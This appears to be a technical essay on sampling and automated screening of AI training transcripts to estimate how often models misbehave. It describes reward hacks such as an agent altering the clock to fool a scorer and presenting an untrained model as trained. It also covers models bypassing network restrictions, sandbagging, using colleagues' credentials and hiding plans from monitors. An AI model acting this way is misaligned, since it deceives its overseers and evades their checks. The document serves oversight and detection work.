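In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe separated chance misses from systematic ones by having people search the same displays twice for a letter T among Ls. When the letters were clear, a miss on the first showing did not predict a miss on the second, so nearly all the errors were due to chance. When the letters varied in contrast against a noisy background, people tended to miss the faint ones both times.

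The same test works with planted transcripts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of instances missed in the first and second readings, and m₁₂ the share missed in both. If all misses were chance, m₁₂ would equal m₁ × m₂. Li and colleagues estimate the share that nobody could have found as:

d = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / (1 − m₁ − m₂ + m₁₂)

For example, two readings might each miss 40 of 100 planted instances, with 28 missed in both. If the misses were independent, about 16 would be missed in both. The formula gives 0.12/0.48, so readers would miss about a quarter of the instances every time, and each reading would miss a fifth of the others by chance. Further readings could raise the share found from 60% to at most about 75%.

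If a hack is obvious in half its instances and invisible in the rest, the average s is 0.5 and the formula still gives the right chance of finding at least one. But averaging is a mistake when the doubt is about whether readers can recognise the behaviour at all. If a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its readers can't recognise it, the team has at most an 80% chance of catching it, even if they read every transcript in the run.

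Often the team can change the cause. An auditor who doesn't know that graders should never see the model's reasoning needs only a one-line instruction. A reader who can't tell a valid proof from a plausible one can give the proof to a mathematician. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a computer aid that only steered people's attention around the display didn't reduce repeated misses, but one that was given the location of every letter did. For transcripts, a simple program could highlight every edit to a test file or every network request, so that the reader at least looks at those lines.

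The most worrying case is a model that has learned to leave no sign of its misbehaviour. Penalising a model for stating its plans can teach it to hide them, as OpenAI warns. A reader could still see a deleted test in the model's actions, but a deliberately weak answer might look exactly like an honest failure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some reassurance, since a model that struggles to control its reasoning will also struggle to keep its plans out of it. A team that doubts that this holds for its own model needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as server logs or a fresh run of the model's code on inputs it has not seen.

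## Stratified and targeted samples

A team must read 5,990 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.05% of episodes. At ten minutes each, that would take about a thousand hours, and more if readers overlook some instances. A team that knows where the behaviour is likely to occur can read far fewer. It divides the episodes into *strata*, which are groups defined in advance, such as coding tasks and office tasks, and draws a separate random sample from each.

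### The chance of a miss across strata

Suppose a share pₕ of the episodes in stratum h show the behaviour, and someone reads nₕ transcripts from that stratum. All of them are clean with probability (1 − pₕ)^nₕ, as in a simple random sample. The whole check misses the behaviour only if every stratum's sample is clean, so the chances multiply:

chance of a miss = (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

When the rates are small, the approximation behind the rule of three simplifies the product:

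chance of a miss ≈ exp(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …))

The sum n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … is the average number of instances in the sample. For a 95% chance of catching the behaviour, the sum must be about 3, because the chance of missing it is then about e⁻³, or 5%. This holds however the team divides its reading, so the only way to read less is to choose transcripts that are more likely to contain the behaviour.

### Spreading the sample in proportion

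The obvious approach is to divide the reading in proportion to stratum size, so that a stratum with a tenth of the episodes gets a tenth of the reading. Lane, Cannon and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments*, studied this approach for shipments containing several kinds of goods. The IPPC advises inspectors against treating such a shipment as a single lot, which in practice can mean taking a full sample of 600 units from each kind. Lane and colleagues proved that one sample of 600, split in proportion, is enough if the concern is the contamination rate of the whole shipment. A proportional sample's detection probability is at least as high as that of a simple random sample of the same size. The two are equal when every stratum has the same rate, and otherwise the proportional sample's is higher.

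For rare behaviour, a proportional stratified sample has only a tiny advantage over a simple random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a behaviour has a base rate of 0.05%, that the model has network access in 5% of episodes, and that 90% of the instances occur in those episodes. The rate is then 0.9% in episodes with network access and about 0.005% in the rest. A proportional sample of 5,990 transcripts includes about 300 from episodes with network access and has a 95.1% chance of catching the behaviour, compared with 95.0% for a simple random sample of the same size.

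The advantage is larger when the behaviour is common within a stratum. In the earlier example of a habit that appeared on one day out of 50, reading six transcripts from each day raised the chance of catching it from 95% to 98%.

Coverage is a better reason to spread the sample in proportion. A simple random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of missing a stratum that makes up 0.5% of the run, while a proportional sample includes one or two of its transcripts, though that is too few to say much about the stratum. Lane and colleagues warn that inspectors who find contamination in one kind of goods must reject the whole shipment, because they have not inspected the other kinds closely enough to pass them separately. Similarly, if office tasks make up 5% of a 300-transcript sample, the sample includes only 15 of them. Even if all 15 are clean, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate in office tasks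 is about 18%.

Sampling groups out of proportion to their size can lower the chance of detection. Lane and colleagues use the example of a shipment with 20,000 units of one kind and 10,000 of another, and a target contamination rate of 0.5%. Sampling 400 units of the first kind and 200 of the second gives at least a 95% chance of detection, wherever the contamination is. If an inspector sampled 500 and 100 instead, and all the contamination was in the smaller group, the chance would be 78%.

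Taking equal numbers from every stratum is safe only if each stratum gets at least as many transcripts as it would in a proportional sample. Suppose coding tasks make up 70% of a run, office tasks 25% and science tasks 5%. For a target rate of 0.1%, a proportional sample has 2,995 transcripts, including 2,097 from coding tasks. A team that wants equal numbers must therefore read 2,097 from each stratum, or 6,291 in total.

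Lane and colleagues also adjust the split for inspectors who miss more in some strata than in others. Suppose half the episodes are short answers, where readers notice 90% of instances, and half are long tool sessions, where they notice 45%. Readers should then sample twice as many long sessions as short answers. For a target rate of 0.1%, they need to read 4,992 transcripts, 1,664 short and 3,328 long.

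### Reading more where the behaviour is likelier

In the network example, a team that reads only network transcripts needs to read 332 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance, because ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.991 is 331.4. That takes about 55 hours instead of a thousand. The saving comes from *enrichment*, which is the rate in the stratum divided by the rate in the whole run. It equals the stratum's share of the instances divided by its share of the episodes, here 90% divided by 5%, or 18.

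A planner who knew the rate in every stratum would read only from the stratum with the highest rate until she had finished it. If some transcripts took longer to read than others, she would compare instances found per hour instead. Network transcripts that took half an hour each would still yield six times as many instances per hour as random ones that took ten minutes.

Vets have used this approach for mad cow disease. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* (Stärk, Regula and colleagues, 2006) describes programmes that concentrated testing on groups of cattle expected to have more of the disease. The programmes defined these groups by age and by whether the animals had gone to normal slaughter, gone to emergency slaughter or died on the farm.

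The same review warns that people cannot learn where the disease is more common from the targeted programme itself. A team that reads only network transcripts never learns how often the model misbehaves elsewhere, so it can't discover that its guess about where to look was wrong.

The safest way to target is to leave out episodes where the behaviour is impossible. Stärk and colleagues cite work on hard cheese, in which dangerous bacteria so rarely survive production that testing for them isn't worth the cost. If a model could not get round network restrictions in 60% of episodes because it had no tools in them, a team could ignore those episodes. A base rate of 0.05% over the whole run would then be 0.125% among the remaining episodes, and reading 2,396 transcripts would be enough.

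Most targeting is riskier. The table shows what a team can catch by reading 332 transcripts when the base rate stays at 0.05% but the share of instances in the network stratum differs from the planner's guess. In the middle column, the team reads 166 transcripts from the stratum and 166 drawn at random from the whole run.

| Share of instances in the network stratum | All 332 from the stratum | Half from the stratum, half random | All 332 random |
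|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the guess) | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| 50% | 81% | 60% | 15% |
| 20% | 49% | 34% | 15% |
| 5% (spread evenly) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| None | 0% | 8% | 15% |

Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, offers a calculator that makes this kind of comparison. Its "sensitivity ratio" is how many times more likely a targeted sample is to detect a disease than a representative one. In the first row of the table, the ratio is about six.

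Targeting can still help if the team overestimates how concentrated the behaviour is in the stratum. Even if the stratum holds only a fifth of the instances, a transcript from it is three times as likely to contain one as a transcript chosen at random. If the behaviour is spread evenly, targeting is as likely to detect it as random reading, because a network transcript is as likely as any other to contain it. Targeting does worse than random reading only when the stratum has less than its share of instances, and if it has none, the team could read all of it and find nothing.

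### Grounds for targeting and what they miss

A developer can sort episodes by facts that its training system already records, without anyone reading them. Five common-sense grounds are below.

| Where to read more | Why misbehaviour may be commoner there | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with unusually high or suddenly rising reward | A hack can earn more than honest work | Hacks that earn an ordinary full mark, failed attempts and deliberately poor work |
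| New environments | Nobody has found and repaired their loopholes yet | Loopholes in old environments that only a more capable model can exploit |
| Episodes with access to tools | The model can do more, including more harm | Dishonest answers to plain questions |
| Very long episodes | The model takes more steps and may get stuck | Shortcuts that end an episode early |
| Late training | The model is close to the one that users will get | Habits that training rewarded early and later removed |

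Samples chosen on some of these grounds could have missed failures of Claude models described earlier. Mythos Preview tried to get round its network restrictions about five times as often as it succeeded. The failed attempts probably did not raise its reward, so a search for high rewards could have missed most of them. Opus 4.5's unfaithful reasoning appeared on science and mathematics questions, many of which may not have involved tools. Unacceptable sexual content appeared in early versions of Opus 4.6, so a sample from late training might have missed it.

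A team looking for models that bypass network restrictions should define the stratum as every episode in which the model could run commands. Mythos Preview bypassed such restrictions, and a stratum limited to episodes in which the developer had granted network access could miss this behaviour, because a restricted environment might be listed as having no access.

METR used several of these clues to build MALT (2025), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which AI agents work on software and research tasks. The transcripts come from tests of 21 models, not from training, and METR has published 7,179 of them. METR searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "fast path", and used a language model to classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every suspected reward hack before it entered the dataset.

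The search found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, broadly defined as attempts to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. In one, the model had to make a fine-tuning script run faster while still training the target model. It linked to the original target model and presented that as the trained one. METR also collected 32 unprompted cases in which a model gave up with ample resources left.

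Each clue misses some cases. In another MALT run, an agent had to make a program faster and instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A search for "hack" or "cheating" would miss this run, because the agent's comment in the code called the change a "performance trick", but the implausibly short time would stand out among the scores. METR also looked for *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance, and found no unprompted examples of its most serious forms. It cautions that real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, which would give no reason to check the score.

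METR presumed another 8,229 runs to be benign without reviewing them by hand, and estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 runs, several times the number of unprompted examples its search found, although some of the mistakes may involve minor behaviour. METR also warns against treating the frequency of labels in MALT as a base rate, because it depends on which tasks produce odd scores and which runs people reviewed.

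A language model can also rate every transcript for suspicious behaviour, which makes for much finer targeting than any of these clues.

### What a targeted sample says about the whole run

The word "targeted" covers two practices. In one, a planner draws at random within each stratum, so every episode has a known chance of selection, though the chances differ. In the other, a reader picks out whatever looks suspicious. Only the first supports an estimate for the whole run. Auditors do not count scanning for unusual items as sampling, and PCAOB's *AS 1105* also excludes testing items because they look suspicious. The IPPC lists "selective or targeted sampling" among the methods without a statistical basis. NAPPO, the North American plant-protection body, considers such samples valid evidence of whether a pest is present but allows only limited statistical inference from them.

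With random draws inside each stratum, a team can recover the overall rate by *inverse-probability weighting*. It counts each finding as one divided by that episode's chance of selection. If a reader had a 1 in 200 chance of drawing a transcript, a finding in it stands for 200 instances in the run. The estimated base rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes:

estimated base rate = (1/N) × sum over findings of (1 / chance of selection)

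Suppose the run in the network example has a million episodes, 50,000 of them with network access. The team reads 166 transcripts from the network stratum and 166 at random from the whole run. A network episode could be picked in either sample, so its chance of selection is 166/50,000 + 166/1,000,000, or about 1 in 287. For any other episode, the chance is about 1 in 6,024. If readers find two instances, both in network episodes, the team estimates 574 instances, or 0.057% of episodes, which is close to the true count of 500.

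Suppose the readers find a third instance, in an episode without network access. It counts as 6,024 instances, and the estimate rises to about 6,600, or 0.66%. Over many repeated samples, the estimates would average out to the true rate, but any one of them can be far off. In this example, 50 of the 500 instances lie outside the stratum. More than 99% of samples contain none of those 50, so their estimates leave those instances out. In the rest, finding just one of them makes the estimate more than ten times too high.

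A team that gets such a finding should report it separately rather than rely on the weighted rate. The finding establishes that the behaviour occurs outside the stratum. To learn how often, the team has to read more transcripts from outside the stratum, which lowers the weight of each finding.

A clean targeted sample directly bounds the rate only within its stratum. If a team reads 332 network transcripts and finds no instances, the upper bound for network episodes is 0.9%. If network episodes contain 90% of all instances, the bound for the whole run is 0.05%. Without that assumption, the team has learned nothing about the other 95% of episodes. Similarly, Stärk and colleagues note that vets cannot extend results from high-risk groups of animals to the general population unless they know how much the risks differ.

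Adding 166 random transcripts gives the team a bound that doesn't depend on this assumption, but it is much weaker. If the team finds no misbehaviour in either half of the sample, the bound for the whole run is 1.8%, the same as if it had read only the random half, because all the misbehaviour could be outside the stratum.

### Generating examples instead of waiting for them

Targeting selects among transcripts that already exist. A developer can also change the model so that it misbehaves more often, generate new transcripts and then correct for the change. This is *importance sampling*, and the correction works much like inverse-probability weighting. If the altered model produces some harmful answer with a probability of 1%, and the original would produce it with a probability of 0.001%, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an instance. In general:

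estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (original model's probability / altered model's probability)

where k is the number of answers generated. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the attraction: if an event is rare enough, a plain sample will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to inputs, drawing more of those likely to trigger a rare output and reweighting the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

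In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each request was repeated 10,000 times.

To estimate such rates more efficiently, they made unsafe versions of each model. They measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and added that difference to its activity while it wrote. They reweighted the answers by the formula above. On their tests, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no instance of the behaviour about 95% of the time.

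The altered, unsafe model must be able to produce every answer that the original can. Otherwise the estimate omits some harmful answers with no sign that they are missing, just as a sample drawn only from network episodes omits misconduct elsewhere. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the original model's predictions into the unsafe model's, which serves the same purpose as keeping part of a transcript sample random.

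Building a good altered model is hard. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested ways to generate examples of a rare behaviour that resemble the ones a model would produce by itself, and reported the results in *PosteriorBench*. To measure how often each behaviour occurred, they drew a billion short answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They used these answers to build 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's rate ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, were simple enough for a text search to recognise.

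A method passed only if at least 10% of its answers showed the behaviour. Xun and colleagues then measured how well those answers covered the variety of the real ones and avoided unlikely examples. No method matched the real answers closely while using little computation. Writing special instructions for the model, or steering its internal activity as Angell and colleagues did, took relatively little computation but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning the model on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but someone first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling.

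In one task, the model had to explain the phrase "get sandbagged". The real answers that contained a swear word were mostly explanations that happened to swear, while a steered model's answer was gibberish with a swear word in it. Readers who learned what to look for from steered answers like this one would look for the wrong thing. Steering always passed the threshold for swearing but never for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues may have had better results partly because they tested misbehaviour, such as harmful answers and flattery, that steering may be better at producing.

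The estimated rates were also inaccurate. With 960 answers per estimate, the most accurate method was off by a factor of about four on average, and the best of the less resource-intensive methods were typically off by a factor of 20 or more. Methods given too few answers mostly underestimated the rates, which would make a model look safer than it is. Blending in the original model made every method tested more faithful.

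Xun and colleagues tried the methods that need less compute on two larger models, with about 30 billion parameters, and the estimates were still far from the true values. Every method also did worse on two behaviours that were more complicated and occurred in longer answers. Their benchmark covers only single answers, so an episode with hundreds of tool calls would probably be harder still.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They pause the model at intervals as it writes, use its internal activity to judge which unfinished answers seem most likely to end in the rare event, and give those answers more of the remaining samples. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling.

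These methods estimate how likely one version of a model is to misbehave on a given prompt, which is not what someone reading transcripts to check a training run wants to find out. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change that likelihood by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a whole run. Generated examples may still help show readers what a behaviour can look like, if someone checks that the examples are realistic.

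### Dividing the reading between targeted and random parts

With a large budget, a small targeted part gives most of the benefit. The table divides 3,000 readings in the network example.

| From the network stratum | Random | Chance if 90% of instances are in the stratum | Chance if none are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 332 | 2,668 | 99% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | over 99.9% | 53% |
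| 3,000 | 0 | over 99.9% | 0% |

Moving the first 332 readings into the stratum raises the chance of catching the behaviour by 21 percentage points if the guess is right and lowers it by four if the guess is completely wrong. Moving another 1,168 raises the chance by only about one further point if the guess is right and lowers it by a further 21 if it is completely wrong.

A planner can also calculate where to stop. Let g be her probability that the guess is right, a the rate in the stratum if it is, and b the base rate over the whole run. If a wrong guess would mean that the stratum contains no instances, the number of targeted readings that gives the best average chance is about:

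ln[g(a − b) / ((1 − g)b)] / a

Each targeted transcript that doesn't show the behaviour makes the reader's guess about where to look less plausible, until the next random transcript is more likely to contain the behaviour than the next targeted one. If the behaviour appears in 0.9% of targeted transcripts when her guess is right (a) and in 0.05% of random transcripts (b), she reaches this point after about 160 targeted transcripts if she gives her guess a 20% chance of being right, 315 if she gives it 50% and 470 if she gives it 80%. These numbers do not depend on the size of her reading budget.

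If the budget is about 300 readings, the formula assigns all or nearly all of them to the stratum unless the planner doubts her guess. That is reasonable for one well-understood behaviour, but the team should then limit its claim to that stratum. If half the readings were chosen at random, they would have only an 8% chance of catching the same behaviour outside the stratum.

The random part becomes more valuable when a team is looking for several behaviours, because each targeted part helps find only one or two of them, while the random part can catch any behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of. With 3,000 readings, a team might take 300 from each of four strata and 1,800 at random. The random part has an 83% chance of catching a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1%, and a 59% chance at 0.05%, wherever the behaviour occurs. If none of the 1,800 random readings shows the behaviour, the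 upper bound on its rate across the whole run is about 0.17%.

The team should set the split before reading and record which part each transcript came from. If readers find misbehaviour in the random part that falls outside all four strata, the team should look for similar cases and redraw the strata before the next check.

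## Letting a model screen transcripts before people read them

A team can also use a *screen* to choose individual transcripts to read. A screen is an automatic check, usually by a language model, that goes through every transcript in a run, or a large sample, and flags some for people to read. People then read flagged transcripts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. They need both because a screen can flag clean transcripts and miss bad ones.

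### Reading what the screen flags

Suppose a run has 100,000 transcripts and 50 of them contain the behaviour, a base rate of 0.05%. The screen's *recall* is 80%, meaning it flags 40 of the 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the clean transcripts, or about 1,000, so people receive about 1,040 transcripts. The screen's *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are true instances, is 40 divided by 1,040, or 3.8%.

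Only one in 26 flagged transcripts contains the behaviour, but that is 77 times the rate in the whole run. Someone who reads about 75 flagged transcripts, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. At ten minutes each, that takes about twelve and a half hours. To have the same chance with transcripts drawn at random from the whole run, they would need to read about 5,800, which would take nearly a thousand hours.

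In general:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

When the behaviour is rare, the second term in the denominator, which counts false alarms, is much larger than the first, so precision is low even for a good screen. The table shows results for the same run at different values of recall and false-alarm rate.

| Recall | False alarms on clean transcripts | Transcripts flagged | Precision | Flagged transcripts to read for a 95% chance |
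|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 140 | 29% | 9 |
| 80% | 1% | 1,040 | 3.8% | 75 |
| 80% | 5% | 5,040 | 0.8% | 360 |
| 20% | 1% | 1,010 | 1.0% | 260 |

Even the screen in the last row, which misses four instances out of five, cuts the reading from 5,800 transcripts to 260. Low recall is acceptable for a team that only wants to know whether a behaviour occurs, as long as recall isn't zero. A fivefold rise in false alarms adds more reading than losing three quarters of the recall.

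Screening only part of a run also lowers the chance of catching a behaviour. If a screen with 80% recall covers 15% of transcripts, the share Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, it flags about 12% of all instances. It will almost certainly flag at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs 50 times in the run, but has a 47% chance of doing so for a behaviour that occurs five times.

The behaviour is still fairly rare among the flagged transcripts, so the team should plant known examples there too, to measure how many its readers miss.

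### Sampling the unflagged pile

In the same example, ten bad transcripts remain among the roughly 98,960 that the screen passed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people must read about 25,600 unflagged transcripts, which would take one person more than two years. That is over four times the reading needed to find an instance in the unscreened run, because the screen has removed most of the instances. A better screen makes it harder to find an example of what it misses. If recall were 20%, 40 instances would remain and reading about 7,100 transcripts would be enough.

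Lawyers face the same problem when a court case requires one side to hand over its relevant documents. That side may hold millions, so software sorts them and people read only some. The lawyers then need evidence that they haven't missed many relevant documents. In an *elusion test*, they draw a random sample from the documents they don't plan to hand over or review, and count the relevant ones. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for this work, explains that the test has become popular because, when relevant documents are very rare, lawyers have to read a burdensome number of randomly chosen documents to get a useful estimate of recall.

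The rate from an elusion test is easier to measure than recall but easy to misread. Suppose people have read all 1,040 flagged transcripts, found the 40 instances, and then found nothing in a sample of the unflagged ones.

| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Most instances that could remain (95% bound) | Lowest recall compatible with this | Chance of a clean sample if 10 remain | Chance of a clean sample if 50 remain |
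|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 4% | 97% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 97 | 29% | 74% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 59% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 25,600 | 10 | 80% | 5% | under 0.1% |

After reading 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finding no instances, the developer can report that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts contain the behaviour. But the base rate was already below that, at 0.05%, before any screening, so a screen that catches nothing (the last column) would pass this test about a fifth of the time. A clean elusion test therefore supports a bound on the number of instances left behind, but it supports a claim about recall only when that bound is small compared with the number of instances people found among the flagged transcripts.

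It also doesn't detect mistakes by the people who read the flagged pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the test alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. If readers notice only 32 of the 40 flagged instances, even a perfect count of the 10 in the unflagged pile would suggest a recall of 32 out of 42, or 76%. The screen and the readers together have caught 32 out of 50, or 64%.

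Developers who publish such figures should also define them. Grossman and Cormack (2013), in *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review*, set out a common vocabulary for document review because people were using one term for different things. For the screen in the example, "false-positive rate" could likewise mean either the share of clean transcripts that are flagged (1%) or the share of flags that are wrong (96%).

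### How often automatic judges miss things

The recall of 80% in the example is an assumption, and researchers who have checked automatic judges against people have sometimes found much worse.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated varied conversations with it, and an analyst read the full transcripts and recorded faults, such as an order placed without a clear confirmation. In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring faults. The agent's automatic check had caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6.3% to 54.7%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects, but the check had marked none of the conversations as failures. Catching none of the 23 defects is still compatible with a recall of up to about 14%.

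The model had detected many of the problems that the check missed. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail result did not depend on those notes, and all 220 passed. A developer that tests only whether a model can recognise misbehaviour may therefore overestimate how much of it reaches a human reader, so recall has to be measured on the transcripts that people receive.

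The percentages may not apply elsewhere, because Zhang and colleagues studied only one agent and deliberately included many conversations of the kind the check handled worst. They expect the check to do better with ordinary customers. The human labels they used as a reference are also incomplete. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common.

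*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for users insulting, threatening or coercing chatbots. It used a list of word patterns and a content-moderation classifier, so its results don't measure the recall of a language-model judge. At least one of the two detectors flagged about 5% of users' messages. In a small elusion test, one of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases (13.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 30.6%).

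That 13.8% is a share of the unflagged messages, and the detectors missed a much higher share of the cases. If the rate held for all unflagged messages, the detectors would have missed about 13 cases in every 100 messages while flagging only five messages. They would then have caught at most about 27% of cases, even if every flag were right. At the lower end of the interval, that maximum would still be just under half. But the 29 messages are a tiny sample and not a simple random one. They were the first in a list and came from a few blocks of one part of the dataset, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests.

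Zeng and colleagues also found that precision varied between categories of the word list, from 1.3% for hatred of a group to 82.4% for attempts to override the model's rules. Correcting one combined rate for false alarms lowered it from 3.0% of messages to 0.90%. The correction did not account for cases that both detectors missed.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used language models to judge whether coding agents went beyond what a user had asked. One judge looked for agents using a colleague's credentials, another for agents getting round a file's read-only protection, and a third for agents changing files when the user had only asked a question. A person then checked ten cases per judge without seeing its verdicts. The judge had flagged four of the ten and passed three, and the other three were borderline.

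The person agreed with the credentials judge in all ten cases. For the read-only judge, two transcripts lacked the evidence to decide, and the person agreed on the other eight. The person agreed with the third judge on seven of ten, which gave a precision of 0.55 after Lim and Neo weighted each case by its chance of selection. Lim and Neo found that in all three disagreements the person had excused edits to comments and documentation, even though the written definition covered such edits, so they kept the judge's verdicts.

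The estimated recall was 1.00 for all three judges, but the check covered too few cases to establish that. The credentials judge flagged between 1% and 6% of runs, depending on the agent. If it also missed the behaviour in 5% of the runs it passed, it would miss about five instances in every 100 runs while catching at most six. Yet three randomly chosen runs that it had passed would all be clean 86% of the time. Lim and Neo say their check is meant to reveal a badly miscalibrated judge and cannot put a tight limit on its errors.

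### Correcting a rate for the screen's mistakes

A developer that knows a screen's recall and false-alarm rate can work back from the share of transcripts it flags to the base rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that clean transcripts would produce, and the division corrects for instances the screen misses. In the example, the screen flags 1.04% of transcripts. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.04%, and dividing by 79% gives 0.05%, the true base rate.

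The formula works here only because the false-alarm rate is known exactly. About 1,000 of the 1,040 flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. If the developer measured the false-alarm rate by running the screen on 1,000 transcripts known to be clean, and it flagged ten, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. With the lower figure, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.6%, which is twelve times too high, and with the upper figure it gives a negative number. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take nearly four million clean transcripts, about forty times as many as the whole run contains.

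The developer would get a better estimate by having people read the flagged transcripts. Reading all 1,040 would take about 173 hours and replace an uncertain estimate of the false alarms with a count of 40 true instances. If the readers recognise every instance, only the model's recall remains uncertain, and that affects the estimate less. A recall of 90% would imply 44 instances in the run, and 60% would imply 67.

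The formula also fails when a screen flags nothing, because it then returns zero or less whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their batch of 100 conversations, where no correction to a failure rate of zero could have recovered the 23 defects the analyst found.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of corrections becoming unstable when people have labelled only a few examples. Its method combines a small set of outputs labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by a judge. It estimates the failure rate together with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, and keeps the judge's two rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This can bias the result slightly, but it makes extreme estimates less likely. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than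 with earlier methods. In a version that treated outputs separately according to the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than with the best earlier method.

Those gains don't solve the problem when only 0.05% of transcripts contain the behaviour. A random set of 500 labelled transcripts would contain no instances more than three quarters of the time, and would then provide no information about recall. The method's usual range for recall would in that case run from about 12% to 88%.

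### When the screen is used on a different agent

Measuring a screen's error rates takes a lot of work, so a developer may want to measure them once and reuse the figures. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show when reused figures can be wrong. The accuracy of a model judge, such as a screen, can depend on the length of a transcript or the kind of task, and agents differ in the transcripts they produce. The judge's average error rates can therefore change from one agent to the next, even if it would treat the same transcript the same way whichever agent produced it.

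They derive the resulting error in the corrected rate. In the terms used here:

error = [p × (new recall − old recall) + (1 − p) × (new false-alarm rate − old false-alarm rate)] / (old recall − old false-alarm rate)

For a rare behaviour, p is close to zero and 1 − p is close to one, so a change in the false-alarm rate matters far more than a change in recall. Suppose we use the screen from the example, with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, on a second agent that misbehaves in 0.05% of episodes. If recall falls to 40%, the corrected rate is 0.025%, half the true rate. If recall stays at 80% but the false-alarm rate rises to 1.5%, the corrected rate is 0.68%, almost fourteen times the true rate.

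Judges' error rates can vary by far more than that. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, in which experts labelled web-browsing agents' attempts as successes or failures. Three automatic judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes in the shortest third of transcripts, but between 18% and 48% in the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not have caused the drop. The judges were also looking for success, not misconduct. Still, a team that tests its screen on short transcripts has little reason to expect the same recall on long ones. Because the model changes during training, error rates measured on early transcripts may not hold for later ones either.

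Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. If the judge is right about a particular transcript 30% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right only 22% of the time.

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of each agent's transcripts, with known selection probabilities. The estimate for each agent is then unbiased even if the team is wrong about the judge's error rates. They tested this mostly on partly simulated data. When they reused one pair of judge error rates across four agents, the estimated success rate of one agent was off by 24.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking of all four was wrong in every one of 250 trials. With random human checks, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

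An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In another of their simulations, people checked 12% of the episodes, and a typical estimate was off by about two percentage points. An error of that size is small enough for comparing agents that succeed about half the time, but it is forty times the base rate in the example, so a random check with that much error could not measure such a rare behaviour.

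### How much to rely on the screen

Screening is often the only practical way to find behaviour that occurs at rates below 0.1%. Anthropic's published rate for network bypasses, for example, came from an automated review. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that automated monitoring covers all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, according to Business Today's *How OpenAI is monitoring its advanced AI models*. A developer with that much coverage need not worry that its sample is too small to include a rare behaviour.

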